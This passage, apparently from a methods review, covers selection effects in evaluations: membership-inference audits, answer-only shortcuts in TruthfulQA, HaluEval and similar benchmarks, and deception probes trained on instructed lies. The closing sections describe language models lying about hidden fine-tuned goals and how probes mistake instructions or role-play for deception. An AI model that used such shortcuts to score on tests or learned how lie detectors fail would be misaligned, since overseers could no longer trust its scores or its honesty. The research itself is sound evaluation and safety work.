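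Other researchers randomly assign texts to the training data themselves. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into ordinary web text and trained models on the result. They chose at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The table gives the AUC of the simple loss attack on a model with 8 billion parameters. The non-members are the texts that appeared 0 times.

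| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Test questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The attacks do work when a text appears often enough in the training data, although the audits showed that the old test sets could not support the claims made about them. For a text that appears once, the best of the four attacks that Wei and colleagues tried reached only 0.58.

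A stronger attack does somewhat better on texts that appear once. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of the same set of texts. About half of the models were therefore trained on any given text, and the attacker checks whether the target model's loss on that text is closer to their losses or to those of the other models. This controls for how easy the text is to predict. On models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the AUC after a single pass through the data ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. In another experiment, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. An outsider could not afford to train 128 copies of a commercial model, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an author could achieve.

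Without a random split, a tester can try to match the classes instead. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OLMo-Detect* for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They took non-members from the same sources as the training data and removed those that overlapped substantially with it. The same one-sided filter caused problems with the Pile, but they then searched for members with similar word frequencies, lengths and, where available, dates. A blind word classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 in all nine domains. The smallest domain has only 113 texts per class, so the standard error of its AUC is at least about 0.04, and small differences between the classes could remain undetected.

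The best of the 18 attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. Most of the detectable texts came from purpose-built mathematics datasets. The more effective attacks averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but between 0.50 and 0.64 on web pages, papers, code and chats. The number of copies in the training data did not explain the difference. The results are encouraging for people checking whether a model was trained on a benchmark, since GSM8K is one, but they offer little help to novelists checking whether it was trained on their books.

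Shi and colleagues also made a mismatched version by choosing the members at random. Scores changed by as much as 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the loss attack's AUC rose by 0.29, while the Zlib attack's fell by 0.31. A selection effect can therefore hide real evidence that a text was in the training data, as well as create false evidence.

Which attack performs best also depends on the test. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, has the highest published score on WikiMIA. On the matched OLMo texts, it averaged 0.56, behind the plain loss at 0.65, and Zlib, one of the oldest attacks, scored highest. But Min-K%++ was generally the best attack in Wei and colleagues' experiments, so the clean tests do not give a consistent ranking either.

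Blind baselines are now a normal precaution. For example, *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a word classifier to check its own evaluation data.

### Running the same test on a substitute model

Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, studied how to tell whether a whole table was in a tabular foundation model's training data. Such a model takes a table with some labelled rows and predicts the labels of other rows without further training. They used a different kind of blind baseline.

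The team altered each table in many ways and recorded how the model's predictions changed. In one alteration, they copied the rows in question, with wrong labels, into the labelled part of the table. A model that had trained on the table might still give the right answers. The results give up to 678 numbers per table, and a classifier learns from them to distinguish tables known to be in the training data from tables known not to be.

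Members and non-members may differ in ways unrelated to training. The team therefore repeated the procedure on a second model, TabPFN-2.5, which was trained only on newly generated artificial tables. None of the test tables were in its training data, so any success in telling the two groups apart must come from differences between the tables themselves. Only the excess over the procedure's score on TabPFN-2.5 counts as evidence of membership.

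| Model | AUC | AUC with the substitute | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.994 | 0.689 | 0.31 |
| TabDPT | 0.695 | 0.611 | 0.08 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.539 | 0.497 | 0.04 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.542 | 0.560 | −0.02 |

More than half of the gap between TabDPT's 0.695 and chance comes from the tables themselves, though without the substitute the score would look like a clear leak. The excess over the substitute also depends on the classifier, and was −0.01 with logistic regression. The result for SAP-RPT-1-OSS is much more convincing evidence of a leak.

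This baseline can find differences that a word count or a list of dates would miss, because it uses the same measurements as the attack. But subtracting AUCs is a rough correction. If the substitute had scored 0.95, even a perfect audit would have had an excess of only 0.05. A substitute score below chance inflates the excess. In a second version of the audit, which uses only known non-members, SAP-RPT-1-OSS scored 0.652 and the substitute 0.442. The excess is 0.21, but the model's score is only 0.15 above chance.

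The substitute may also respond less strongly than the target to whatever distinguishes the tables. If so, part of the excess is still a selection effect. The best substitute would have the same design and nearly the same training data as the target. Wei and colleagues trained such pairs, with a standard version of each main model that did not see the inserted texts.

The classifier audit also holds out one table at a time and pools the scores, which exposes it to the leave-one-out leak, especially when there are few tables. Since the substitute goes through the same procedure, the subtraction should also remove some of this error.

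## Truthfulness and hallucination benchmarks: telling right answers from wrong ones by their form

A blind baseline, which uses the answers without the question, can also check a question-answering benchmark for leakage. If the baseline can still pick out the right answer, models may be able to score well without knowing the facts.

Labels can leak in truthfulness benchmarks, which test whether a model prefers true answers to false ones, and in hallucination benchmarks, which test whether a detector recognises statements that a language model has made up. The right answers (the positives) often come from an existing source, but someone has to write the wrong ones (the negatives). If the two differ in style, this selection effect can let a model or detector tell them apart without judging whether they are true.

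### Three versions of TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced 817 questions that people are prone to answer with a misconception. One asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The right answer is that the seeds pass through your digestive system, and a wrong one is that watermelons grow in your stomach.

In the original version, a model writes its own answer, and a person or another model grades it. To help with grading, the team wrote several right and wrong reference answers to each question, many of them paraphrases of each other. They also wrote a multiple-choice version with one right answer and usually four or five wrong ones per question.

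Paraphrases help a grader, but in a multiple-choice test they can reveal wrong answers. If the options include "You will have seven years of bad luck" and "Bad luck will follow you for seven years", both must be wrong, because only one option can be right. A model can also look for the odd one out, such as "Nothing happens" in a list of misfortunes. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that a simple decision tree using rules like these could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. Random guessing would get about 22%.

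Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a two-choice version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Each question has one right answer and one wrong answer, which they picked by hand to be similar in format and length where possible.

They also argue that scores on the old version are probably still valid. Models' scores on the two versions were highly correlated, and nearly all models did better with two options, which suggested that the extra options had not given them useful clues. But guessing is easier with two options. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 60% with five options and 75% with two. If it could always rule out two of the five as paraphrases, its five-option score would still be only 67%. The correlation is better evidence, because it would probably be weaker if only some models used the trick.

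### Six features and no question

Having only two options removes the paraphrases, but right and wrong answers can still differ in style. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited the 790 pairs in the two-choice version using six features of each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negations it contains
- how much of it consists of hedges, such as "probably"
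- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct

They trained a logistic regression on these features, and in cross-validation it classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. They kept both answers to each question in the same fold, so every fold was exactly half positive and the leak from pooling small folds could not occur.

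Most of the signal comes from negation.

| Features removed | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.715 |
| Hedging | 0.707 |
| Length, word length and variety | 0.674 |
| Both negation features | 0.592 |

The word "no" occurs in 195 of the right answers and only 49 of the wrong ones. For a feature that is either present or absent, the AUC is ½ plus half the difference between the shares of right and wrong answers that contain it, so this word alone gives 0.5 + (195 − 49)/(2 × 790), or 0.59. "Nothing" occurs in 61 right answers and no wrong ones. Both words are more common in right answers because the questions are about misconceptions, and the right answers often deny something.

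The project page of *Judging by the Cover* points out that the classifier's 68.9% is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard in September 2026. This comparison is weak because the models were answering questions, while the classifier was sorting answers. When Evans and colleagues introduced the two-choice version, they thought the best model they tested was already close to human performance, a score too high for six surface features to explain.

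### How the wrong answers became longer

The clue is much stronger in HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. For its question-answering part, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions and their right answers from an existing dataset, HotpotQA. ChatGPT then wrote two wrong answers to each question and chose the more plausible one.

Their instructions said that a wrong answer "can only have about 5 more words" than the right one. This limit allowed wrong answers to be longer but didn't ask for any to be shorter, and ChatGPT exceeded it anyway. Namjoo and colleagues found that the wrong answers average 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3. The six features have an AUC of 0.973, which falls to 0.544 without the three related to length and word variety.

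In the first HaluEval tests, ChatGPT classified only 62.6% of the question-answering items correctly, and GPT-3 scored at chance. Li and colleagues concluded that hallucinations are hard to recognise, yet the six-feature classifier gets 94.4% of the same kind of item right. The classifier learned from labelled examples, while the language models had no training on the benchmark. Without such training, a model that sees one answer at a time has no information linking length to wrong answers. The shortcut was in the test set from the start, but it could help only detectors trained or adjusted on similar data.

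HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 items come directly from HaluEval. On those items, the six features have an AUC of 0.971. Researchers still use these items. For example, *Token-Guard* (2026) tests a method for reducing hallucinations on six parts of HaluBench, including the HaluEval questions.

In *MedHallu* (2025), the right answers are conclusions from medical research papers, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The six features separate the two with an AUC of 0.821, compared with 0.710 for word count alone, so the answers differ in more than length, which is unsurprising given their different sources. MedHallu is part of *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks. *aiXamine* (2026) still uses TruthfulQA to compare recent models.

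### Benchmarks with weaker clues

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on eleven other benchmarks. The table includes five of them.

| Benchmark | What the classifier has to separate | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | right and made-up answers | 0.944 | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | right and made-up medical answers | 0.742 | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | true answers and misconceptions | 0.689 | 0.715 |
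| MultiNLI | sentences that another sentence implies or contradicts | 0.622 | 0.641 |
| FEVER | true and false factual claims | 0.548 | 0.578 |
| OpenBookQA | right and wrong answers to science questions | 0.750 | 0.542 |
| BoolQ | questions whose answer is yes or no | 0.618 | 0.525 |
| PIQA | good and bad ways to do everyday tasks | 0.502 | 0.509 |

Accuracy can be misleading here. OpenBookQA has three wrong answers for every right one, so a classifier that labels every answer wrong is correct 75% of the time. Its AUC would be 0.5, the same as chance.

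A low AUC means only that these six features don't separate the classes. On SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, their AUC is 0.591, but earlier classifiers trained on the words of the second sentence alone reached about 67% accuracy. Guessing among the three labels would get about a third right.

### Length in models' own answers

Length might also be real evidence of a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined answers that two open models had written, with another language model judging which were right. The wrong answers tended to be longer, and length alone distinguished them from right answers with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.73, depending on the model and the dataset. But the judge counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal is usually a full sentence, while a right answer can be a single name, so refusals may account for some of the difference.

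Length can therefore help a detector in real use, but much less than it does on HaluEval, where most of the gap comes from how the benchmark was made.

Some studies exaggerate the role of length through their labels. They count an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, is below 0.3. Suppose the reference has two words and a model's answer has n words, including both of those in the right order. Then 2/n of the answer matches the reference and all of the reference appears in the answer, which gives

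ROUGE-L = 4/(n + 2)

A twelve-word answer scores 0.29, so a correct answer in a full sentence gets labeled a "hallucination". A detector that responds to length will then appear to work well.

Switching from ROUGE labels to the language model's labels changed which detector looked best. On Mistral's answers to real search queries, the detector eRank had the highest AUC of six with ROUGE labels, 0.925, but 0.678 with the language model's labels. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly, rose from fourth place to first. eRank's output had a correlation of 0.80 with answer length.

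### Detectors trained on HaluEval

It is harder to show that a particular detector has learned the shortcut. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a small language model on HaluEval and measured its F1 score, which is 1 if a detector finds every hallucination without false alarms. On question answering, the model scored 0.97 with the source passage and 0.96 without it. On summaries, removing the source lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.73.

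Chundru and Biswas conclude that the detector compares an answer with its source, and the results on summaries support this. For question answering, they suggest that the wrong answers contain implausible names or numbers, which a detector can notice without the passage. But the detector could also be measuring length, which the six-feature audit shows is enough to tell right answers from wrong ones for most items. On scientific claims from another dataset, the detector had an AUC of 0.515.

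They then trained a text generator to prefer HaluEval's right answers to its wrong ones. The detector flagged 85.5% of the generator's answers before this training and 37.7% afterwards. In HaluEval's question-answering part, the right answers are on average about nine words shorter than the wrong ones, so the generator may partly have learned to write shorter answers. Comparing the length of its answers before and after training would be a simple check.

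*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detectors, many of which use a language model's internal activations. The paper's own detector, DRIFT, had an AUC of 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote the answers itself. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval for a text-only baseline that compares the wording of the made-up answer with that of the reference answer. Because it uses the reference answer, it isn't a blind baseline and might do well even on a fair test.

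They treat HaluBench as free of these problems because they believe models wrote its answers freely. DRIFT had an AUC of 0.915 there, which they count as real detection. But about two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval. If their sample has the same mix and both parts are balanced, 45% of the comparisons used to compute the AUC are between two HaluEval items. A rule that scored 0.971 on those comparisons and guessed on the rest would have an AUC of 0.71. The shared items may also explain why a version of DRIFT trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench, the highest score for any version trained on one benchmark and tested on another. On RAGTruth, which does use answers that models wrote in normal operation, DRIFT scored 0.47.

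### Removing the most revealing pairs

Namjoo and colleagues propose to repair a benchmark by deleting pairs. Their procedure, Audit-Prune, works as follows.

1. Train the six-feature classifier on all the pairs and measure its cross-validated AUC.
2. For each pair, measure how far the right answer differs from the wrong one on each feature, in standard deviations.
3. Keep only the differences that point the same way as the average difference in the whole dataset. Multiply each by the size of the classifier's weight for that feature and add them up.
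4. Delete the pair with the highest total, then retrain the classifier and recalculate everything.
5. Repeat until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit.
6. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC above the limit.

A pair whose right answer begins "Nothing happens" gets a high total if its wrong answer contains no negation. If the wrong answer has more negations than the right one, the negation count adds nothing to the total. Such a pair is likely to stay, and it helps to offset the others.

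With a limit of 0.53, the procedure deleted 403 pairs and then restored 89. The remaining 476 pairs form TruthfulQA-476, on which the classifier has an AUC of 0.528. Recalculating after every deletion is essential, because when the researchers ranked the pairs once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

AFLite, an older method, represents each answer by an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model produces from the text) instead of a fixed list of features. It repeatedly deletes the pairs that simple classifiers predict most easily from the embeddings. With 476 pairs left, AFLite had lowered the six-feature AUC to 0.603, compared with 0.715 for a random selection of the same size.

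This comparison favours Audit-Prune because it measures success by the same six features that Audit-Prune is designed to balance. AFLite might remove more of the clues that those features miss. But the embeddings it uses can also encode whether a statement is true, so AFLite may delete pairs just because the right answer is obviously true. The six features can't detect truth directly, which makes them safer for choosing which pairs to delete. A fairer comparison would test both sets of pairs with a different classifier.

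### What cleaning changes

Namjoo and colleagues tested whether the shortcut affects what a classifier learns. They had language models write two new test sets of 131 pairs each, then checked the answers against sources. One set reverses the usual style, so the right answers are short and direct, while the wrong ones open with a negation and include a hedge. One wrong answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". The other set has ordinary factual questions, and its answers were written without regard to style.

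Nine classifiers were trained on embeddings of TruthfulQA answers and tested on both sets. The table shows their average accuracy, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

| Training data | Reversed style | Natural style |
|---|---|---|
| All 790 pairs | 0.486 | 0.629 |
| 476 random pairs | 0.429 | 0.614 |
| The 476 cleaned pairs | 0.585 | 0.606 |

Cleaning improved eight of the nine classifiers on the reversed set, and five of those improvements were statistically significant. The accuracy of the classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 0.267 to 0.450, so it was still wrong more often than right. On natural answers, none of the nine changed significantly. Their average accuracy fell slightly, but most of that drop also appears with the random pairs, so it probably comes from having less training data.

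The reversed answers are odd sentences, and some may be hard to understand. An automatic check flagged 40 of the 131 wrong answers because the rewriting might have changed their meaning, but the researchers checked the labels and kept them. The low scores are therefore hard to interpret on their own. The gain from cleaning is more reliable, because every classifier was tested on the same sentences before and after.

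The six-feature classifier got every reversed pair wrong, even when trained on the cleaned data. An AUC of 0.528 still leaves a slight preference for the old style. Since the wrong answer has that style in every reversed pair, this is enough to get them all wrong.

These experiments tested classifiers trained on TruthfulQA. Most people use the benchmark to compare language models, and there the effect seems smaller. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 models on the full and cleaned versions, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.915. For random selections of 476 pairs, the correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.961 and fell below 0.915 in 8% of cases, so cleaning changed the ranking little more than deleting pairs at random. All 14 models are small and old by current standards. They include two versions of GPT-2, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. The result doesn't show whether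 cleaning would change the order of today's leading models, which are much better at detecting patterns in a test.

### When "no" is the right answer

Negation belongs in many of the correct answers. If someone asks whether a superstition is true, "no" is usually correct, just as a protein with many known partners is more likely to have another. It is useful for a model to learn scepticism about folk beliefs, but a model that answered "no" to everything would also score well. To distinguish the two, the benchmark would need more questions where the popular belief is a denial and the correct answer is "yes".

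Deleting pairs doesn't add such questions, and it changes what the benchmark covers. Only 6 of the 22 questions about superstitions and 6 of the 21 about myths and fairy tales remain, although TruthfulQA was designed to test this kind of false belief. Only 1 of the 10 questions about politics remains, while all 11 that depend on the speaker's location do. Namjoo and colleagues nonetheless describe the deletions as broad, since every category keeps at least one question.

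The smaller test is also less precise. Removing 40% of the pairs raises the standard error from 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points for a model with a true accuracy of 80%.

Testing the answers alone also misses clues that depend on the question. If right answers repeated more words from the question than wrong ones did, a model could use this overlap to tell them apart, but a classifier given only the answers could not.

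### Answers-only models

A language model can find clues in the answers that any short list of features would miss. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to choose the right answer from the options alone. After training on half of the items in the two-choice TruthfulQA, it chose correctly on 83% of the other half.

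The 83% isn't directly comparable with the 68.9% from the six-feature audit, because Qwen3-4B could compare the two answers, while the audit classified each answer separately. Qwen3-4B can also use factual knowledge to pick the right answer without the question, such as that seeds pass through the digestive system and that watermelons don't grow in stomachs. Part of its score therefore comes from the kind of knowledge that TruthfulQA tests, and we can't determine from the 83% how large that part is.

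Knowledge is less help on benchmarks where several options could be true statements.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Qwen3-4B, options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

To make MMLU-Pro harder, its developers had GPT-4 Turbo write additional wrong options. The score without seeing the question rose, even though the extra options made guessing much less effective. As with HaluEval, the likely cause is that a model wrote many of the wrong answers but not the right ones.

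These scores show what a model can learn from the options, not what models normally do. Without training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that sees the question may not need the clues.

Filtering can also fail to remove these cues. Other researchers had made a cleaned version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and models prompted with only the options scored lower on it than on the original. After training, however, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on the cleaned version and 87% on the original.

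### Letting models answer freely

Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the answer options. In their method, answer matching, a model answers the question in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. The first model isn't shown any options, so it can't use differences between them.

They compared grading methods using Scott's π, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. On difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, a matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. A far larger model that judged answers without a reference scored 0.72, and multiple choice scored 0.26. On science and general knowledge questions, the best matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

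Several open models also fell in the rankings when they had to write their own answers, while some commercial chat models rose. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy dropped by more than 20%. Running the evaluation this way cost about the same as multiple choice or less, because models tend to write longer responses when they have options to consider.

But many existing questions don't work without their options. "Which of these is a mammal?" has no single answer without them. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions they examined because those questions were too vague or had several right answers. They did not test whether a model could fool the grader, for instance by giving several answers at once.

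Answer matching would largely return TruthfulQA to its original version, in which models wrote their own answers and the reference answers helped the grader. The paraphrases that spoiled the multiple-choice version would be useful again, because a truthful reply to a misconception can be worded in many ways.

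## Deception probes: when the label follows the instruction

Some lie detectors are probes, small classifiers that use a language model's activations as input instead of its words. Researchers hope probes can detect lies that nobody could recognise from the text.

To train and test a deception probe, researchers need lies (positives) and honest answers (negatives). Models rarely lie spontaneously, so researchers often instruct them to be honest in half of the examples and to deceive in the other half. A probe can then separate the classes by detecting the instruction. This selection effect comes from how the researchers produced the behaviour, whereas in the truthfulness benchmarks it comes from surface features of the answers.

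### Telling a model to lie

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes a common design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and another tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers then insert the same statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, as the model's reply to both prompts, and ignore the last five tokens. The probe learns to tell which prompt came before the reply.

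Since the replies are identical, their length and wording can't reveal the label. But the instruction defines the label, and the model has not chosen to lie in either case. Testing whether the probe detects lies requires other data.

On ten other datasets, the AUC of this probe ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and was highest on a game whose prompts explicitly tell the model to lie. The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but a probe that detected only the wording of the instruction would show the same pattern.

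Sometimes the honest and lie prompts differ in obvious ways. In Nyoma's *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography had an AUC of 1.0 on science and history. All the lie prompts used the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference. Testing the probe on new subjects can't rule this out, because the template stays the same.

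### How often "told to deceive" means "lied"

When a model writes its own replies, it sometimes disobeys the instruction, so a label for whether it was told to deceive can differ from a label for whether it lied. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, derives how often the two labels agree. Suppose a tester asks every question once with an honest instruction and once with a deceptive one, and every answer is either true or a lie. Let d_honest and d_deceptive be the shares of answers that are lies under each instruction.

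With the honest instruction, the labels agree when the model tells the truth, which has probability 1 − d_honest. With the deceptive instruction, they agree when it lies, which has probability d_deceptive. The two halves are equally large, so

agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Jayabahu tested this in a game where a model knows a secret number, 0 or 1, and a rival asks for it. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% of the time when told to deceive. If it answered 1,000 questions under each instruction, labels based on the instruction would match whether the model lied on 882 + 688 = 1,570 of the 2,000 answers, or 78.5%.

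The same formula gives the AUC of a perfect lie detector when the tester uses the instruction as the label. Lying is a yes-or-no feature, so its AUC is ½ plus half the difference between the two lying rates. On the Llama data, a perfect lie detector would score 0.785, while a detector that only recognised the instruction would score 1.0.

Labelling each answer by whether the model actually lied is fairer, but the instruction can still predict that label. We can use the lying rates to calculate how well it does.

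| Model and deceptive instruction | Lies when told to be honest | Lies when told to deceive | Agreement | AUC of the instruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, standard | 0% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B, softened | 0% | 89.0% | 0.945 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 11.8% | 68.8% | 0.785 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hint only | 0% | 55.3% | 0.776 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B, hint only | 0% | 3.8% | 0.519 | 0.75 |

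In the last row, the model almost always ignored the hint, so the labels agree on little more than half of the answers. But every lie came from the half with the hint, so the instruction still predicts lying with an AUC of 0.75. Low agreement doesn't mean the shortcut is weak.

A better test uses only answers given under the deceptive instruction and measures whether the probe ranks the lies above the truthful answers. For this to work, the model must disobey the instruction often enough to provide truthful answers for comparison. To get at least 25 of them, a tester needs about 500 answers if the model lies 95% of the time and about 2,500 if it lies 99% of the time. If the model always lies, the test is impossible.

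Jayabahu ran this test with five wordings of the instruction, training on four and testing on the fifth. Only two of the wordings produced enough answers of both kinds, and their AUCs were 0.607 and 0.080. In a separate control, the inserted replies didn't state any number, so none of them could be a lie. The probes still told the two instructions apart, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.95 on new questions and wordings. These results come from one simple game, but they show that a probe can succeed at its training task without detecting lies.

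### Training a truth probe on both kinds of context

Another kind of probe is trained to predict the true answer from the model's activations, so that a monitor can compare the prediction with the model's output. Researchers may train such a probe only on cases where they expect the model to answer honestly, which creates a similar ambiguity.

In a second version of Jayabahu's game, the model should tell an ally the secret number and a rival the opposite number. With an ally, the true number and the number the model should say are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could learn either. The two are opposites with a rival, so a probe that has learned what the model should say will rank the rival cases backwards.

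Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it lied to the rival in every test. On these lies, probes trained only on allies had an average AUC of 0.006 over three training runs, while probes trained on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000. An AUC near 0 separates the classes as well as one near 1, but with the ranking reversed, as happened when edges were deleted from the ring of nodes. The 0.006 is therefore not evidence that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

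The comparison is limited because the mixed training set was about twice as large and contained labelled lies, which a developer may not have. The prompt also stated the number, so the probe may have read a copy of it. In a harder version, an instructed Gemma had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is harder to explain by copying.

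Training on allies alone doesn't always reverse the ranking. Two other models had learned to give every rival the same number, and probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on them.

A probe can do well on honest examples and still have this problem. Jayabahu compared a newly trained probe with one trained on another wording, testing both on one wording of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B. Both were perfect on allies, but on the same rival cases the new probe scored 0.080 and the other scored 0.986.

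### Sarcasm, rehearsed lines and translated lies

Another way to expose a shortcut is to keep the features that often accompany deception but remove the intent to deceive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position* with two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama-3.3-70B. One probe was trained on the honest and deceptive prompt pairs described above, and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Every answer in the new tests counts as honest, so any answer a probe flags as deceptive is a false positive.

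| Test | What the model does | Prompt-pair probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Says the opposite of the truth ironically | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Wrong Answers Only | Plays a game that requires false answers | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Recital | Rehearses an actor's line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | Answers as a 14th-century farmer | 4% | 96% |
| Alien | Answers as a visitor from another planet | below 36% | below 36% |
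| Paraphrase | Rewords a character's lie | below 36% | below 36% |
| Translate | Translates a character's lie into Spanish | below 36% | below 36% |

In the recital test, the model might repeat a student's invented excuse that a grandmother had surgery. Both probes usually flagged such lines but flagged translated lies much less often, so a lie in the text isn't enough to trigger them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false information or the general topic of deception, not to the intent to deceive.

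Some of these tests are hard to interpret. In the published examples, the alien says that Russia is the largest country, which is true, while the peasant says that the human eye can see evil spirits. The low rates for the alien may therefore partly reflect true answers. Flagging sarcasm would also be correct for a probe meant to detect any false statement.

False-positive rates also depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports an error in the code that set the threshold for the original probes. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, correcting the error lowered the share of lies the probes caught from at least 96% to 73.2%. If Gupta and colleagues used the original threshold, it may have inflated their false-positive rates.

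### Lies without an instruction

If a probe detects only the instruction to lie, it should fail on lies that nobody requested. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on lies that four language models were instructed to tell. The probes' average AUC was 0.99 on new examples of the same kind but 0.67 on other kinds of lie. For Llama, the drop was smallest on a game whose prompts can also tell the model to lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to detect the instruction.

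They also trained classifiers on the words of the question and reply, without activations. These scored between 0.78 and 0.91 on instructed lies, depending on the model, so the text alone was enough to achieve most of the probes' advantage over chance. Cooney and colleagues found wrong labels in one of the groups of lies that Goyal and colleagues used for testing, which may explain some of the poor transfer.

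*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports better transfer. In one dataset, prompts told Llama-3.1-70B to be honest or deceptive, and the instruction determined the label. In the other, prompts only gave the model a reason to deceive, and a second language model judged whether it had.

| Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
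| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |

An instruction detector could not reach 0.918 on the spontaneous lies, because none of those prompts told the model to lie. The scenarios themselves were also weak predictors of lying, since a probe that used only the activations at the end of the prompt, before the reply began, scored 0.604. The probes could still have learned how deceptive replies are worded, and a text-only classifier would help to check this. The labels are also imperfect, as Luikham checked 120 of the judge's ratings by hand and agreed with the judge 85% of the time on fabrication and 82% on omission.

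### Honest and deceptive answers to the same question

A stricter test keeps the prompt the same and lets only the model's behaviour vary. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 varied transcripts, with equal numbers of each label and controls for length. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, whatever the model's intentions.

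1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if it always gives the same answer. This is taken as the model's belief.
2. Add a hint, presented as an answer key, that points to a different answer.
3. Ask again up to 16 times, to get one answer that matches the belief and one that doesn't.
4. Discard any reply that mentions the answer key.

This left 197 to 601 questions per model. For all but the smallest models, the best probes had AUCs close to 1. Both answers follow the same prompt, so a probe can't predict the label from the prompt's wording. But only the dishonest answer matches the hint, so a probe might detect that match rather than what the model believes.

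Another test uses two models fine-tuned to have different hidden goals. Both deny having a particular goal, but only one is lying. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995, which no classifier could do from the wording of the denial. Because the models have different weights, the probe could have detected traces of fine-tuning on the topic instead of a lie.

Another model provides some evidence against this explanation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but not to free users, and to deny doing so. The probe detected the false denials to enterprise customers with an AUC of 0.997 but flagged only 2% of the denials to free users, so fine-tuning on the topic was not enough to trigger the probe.

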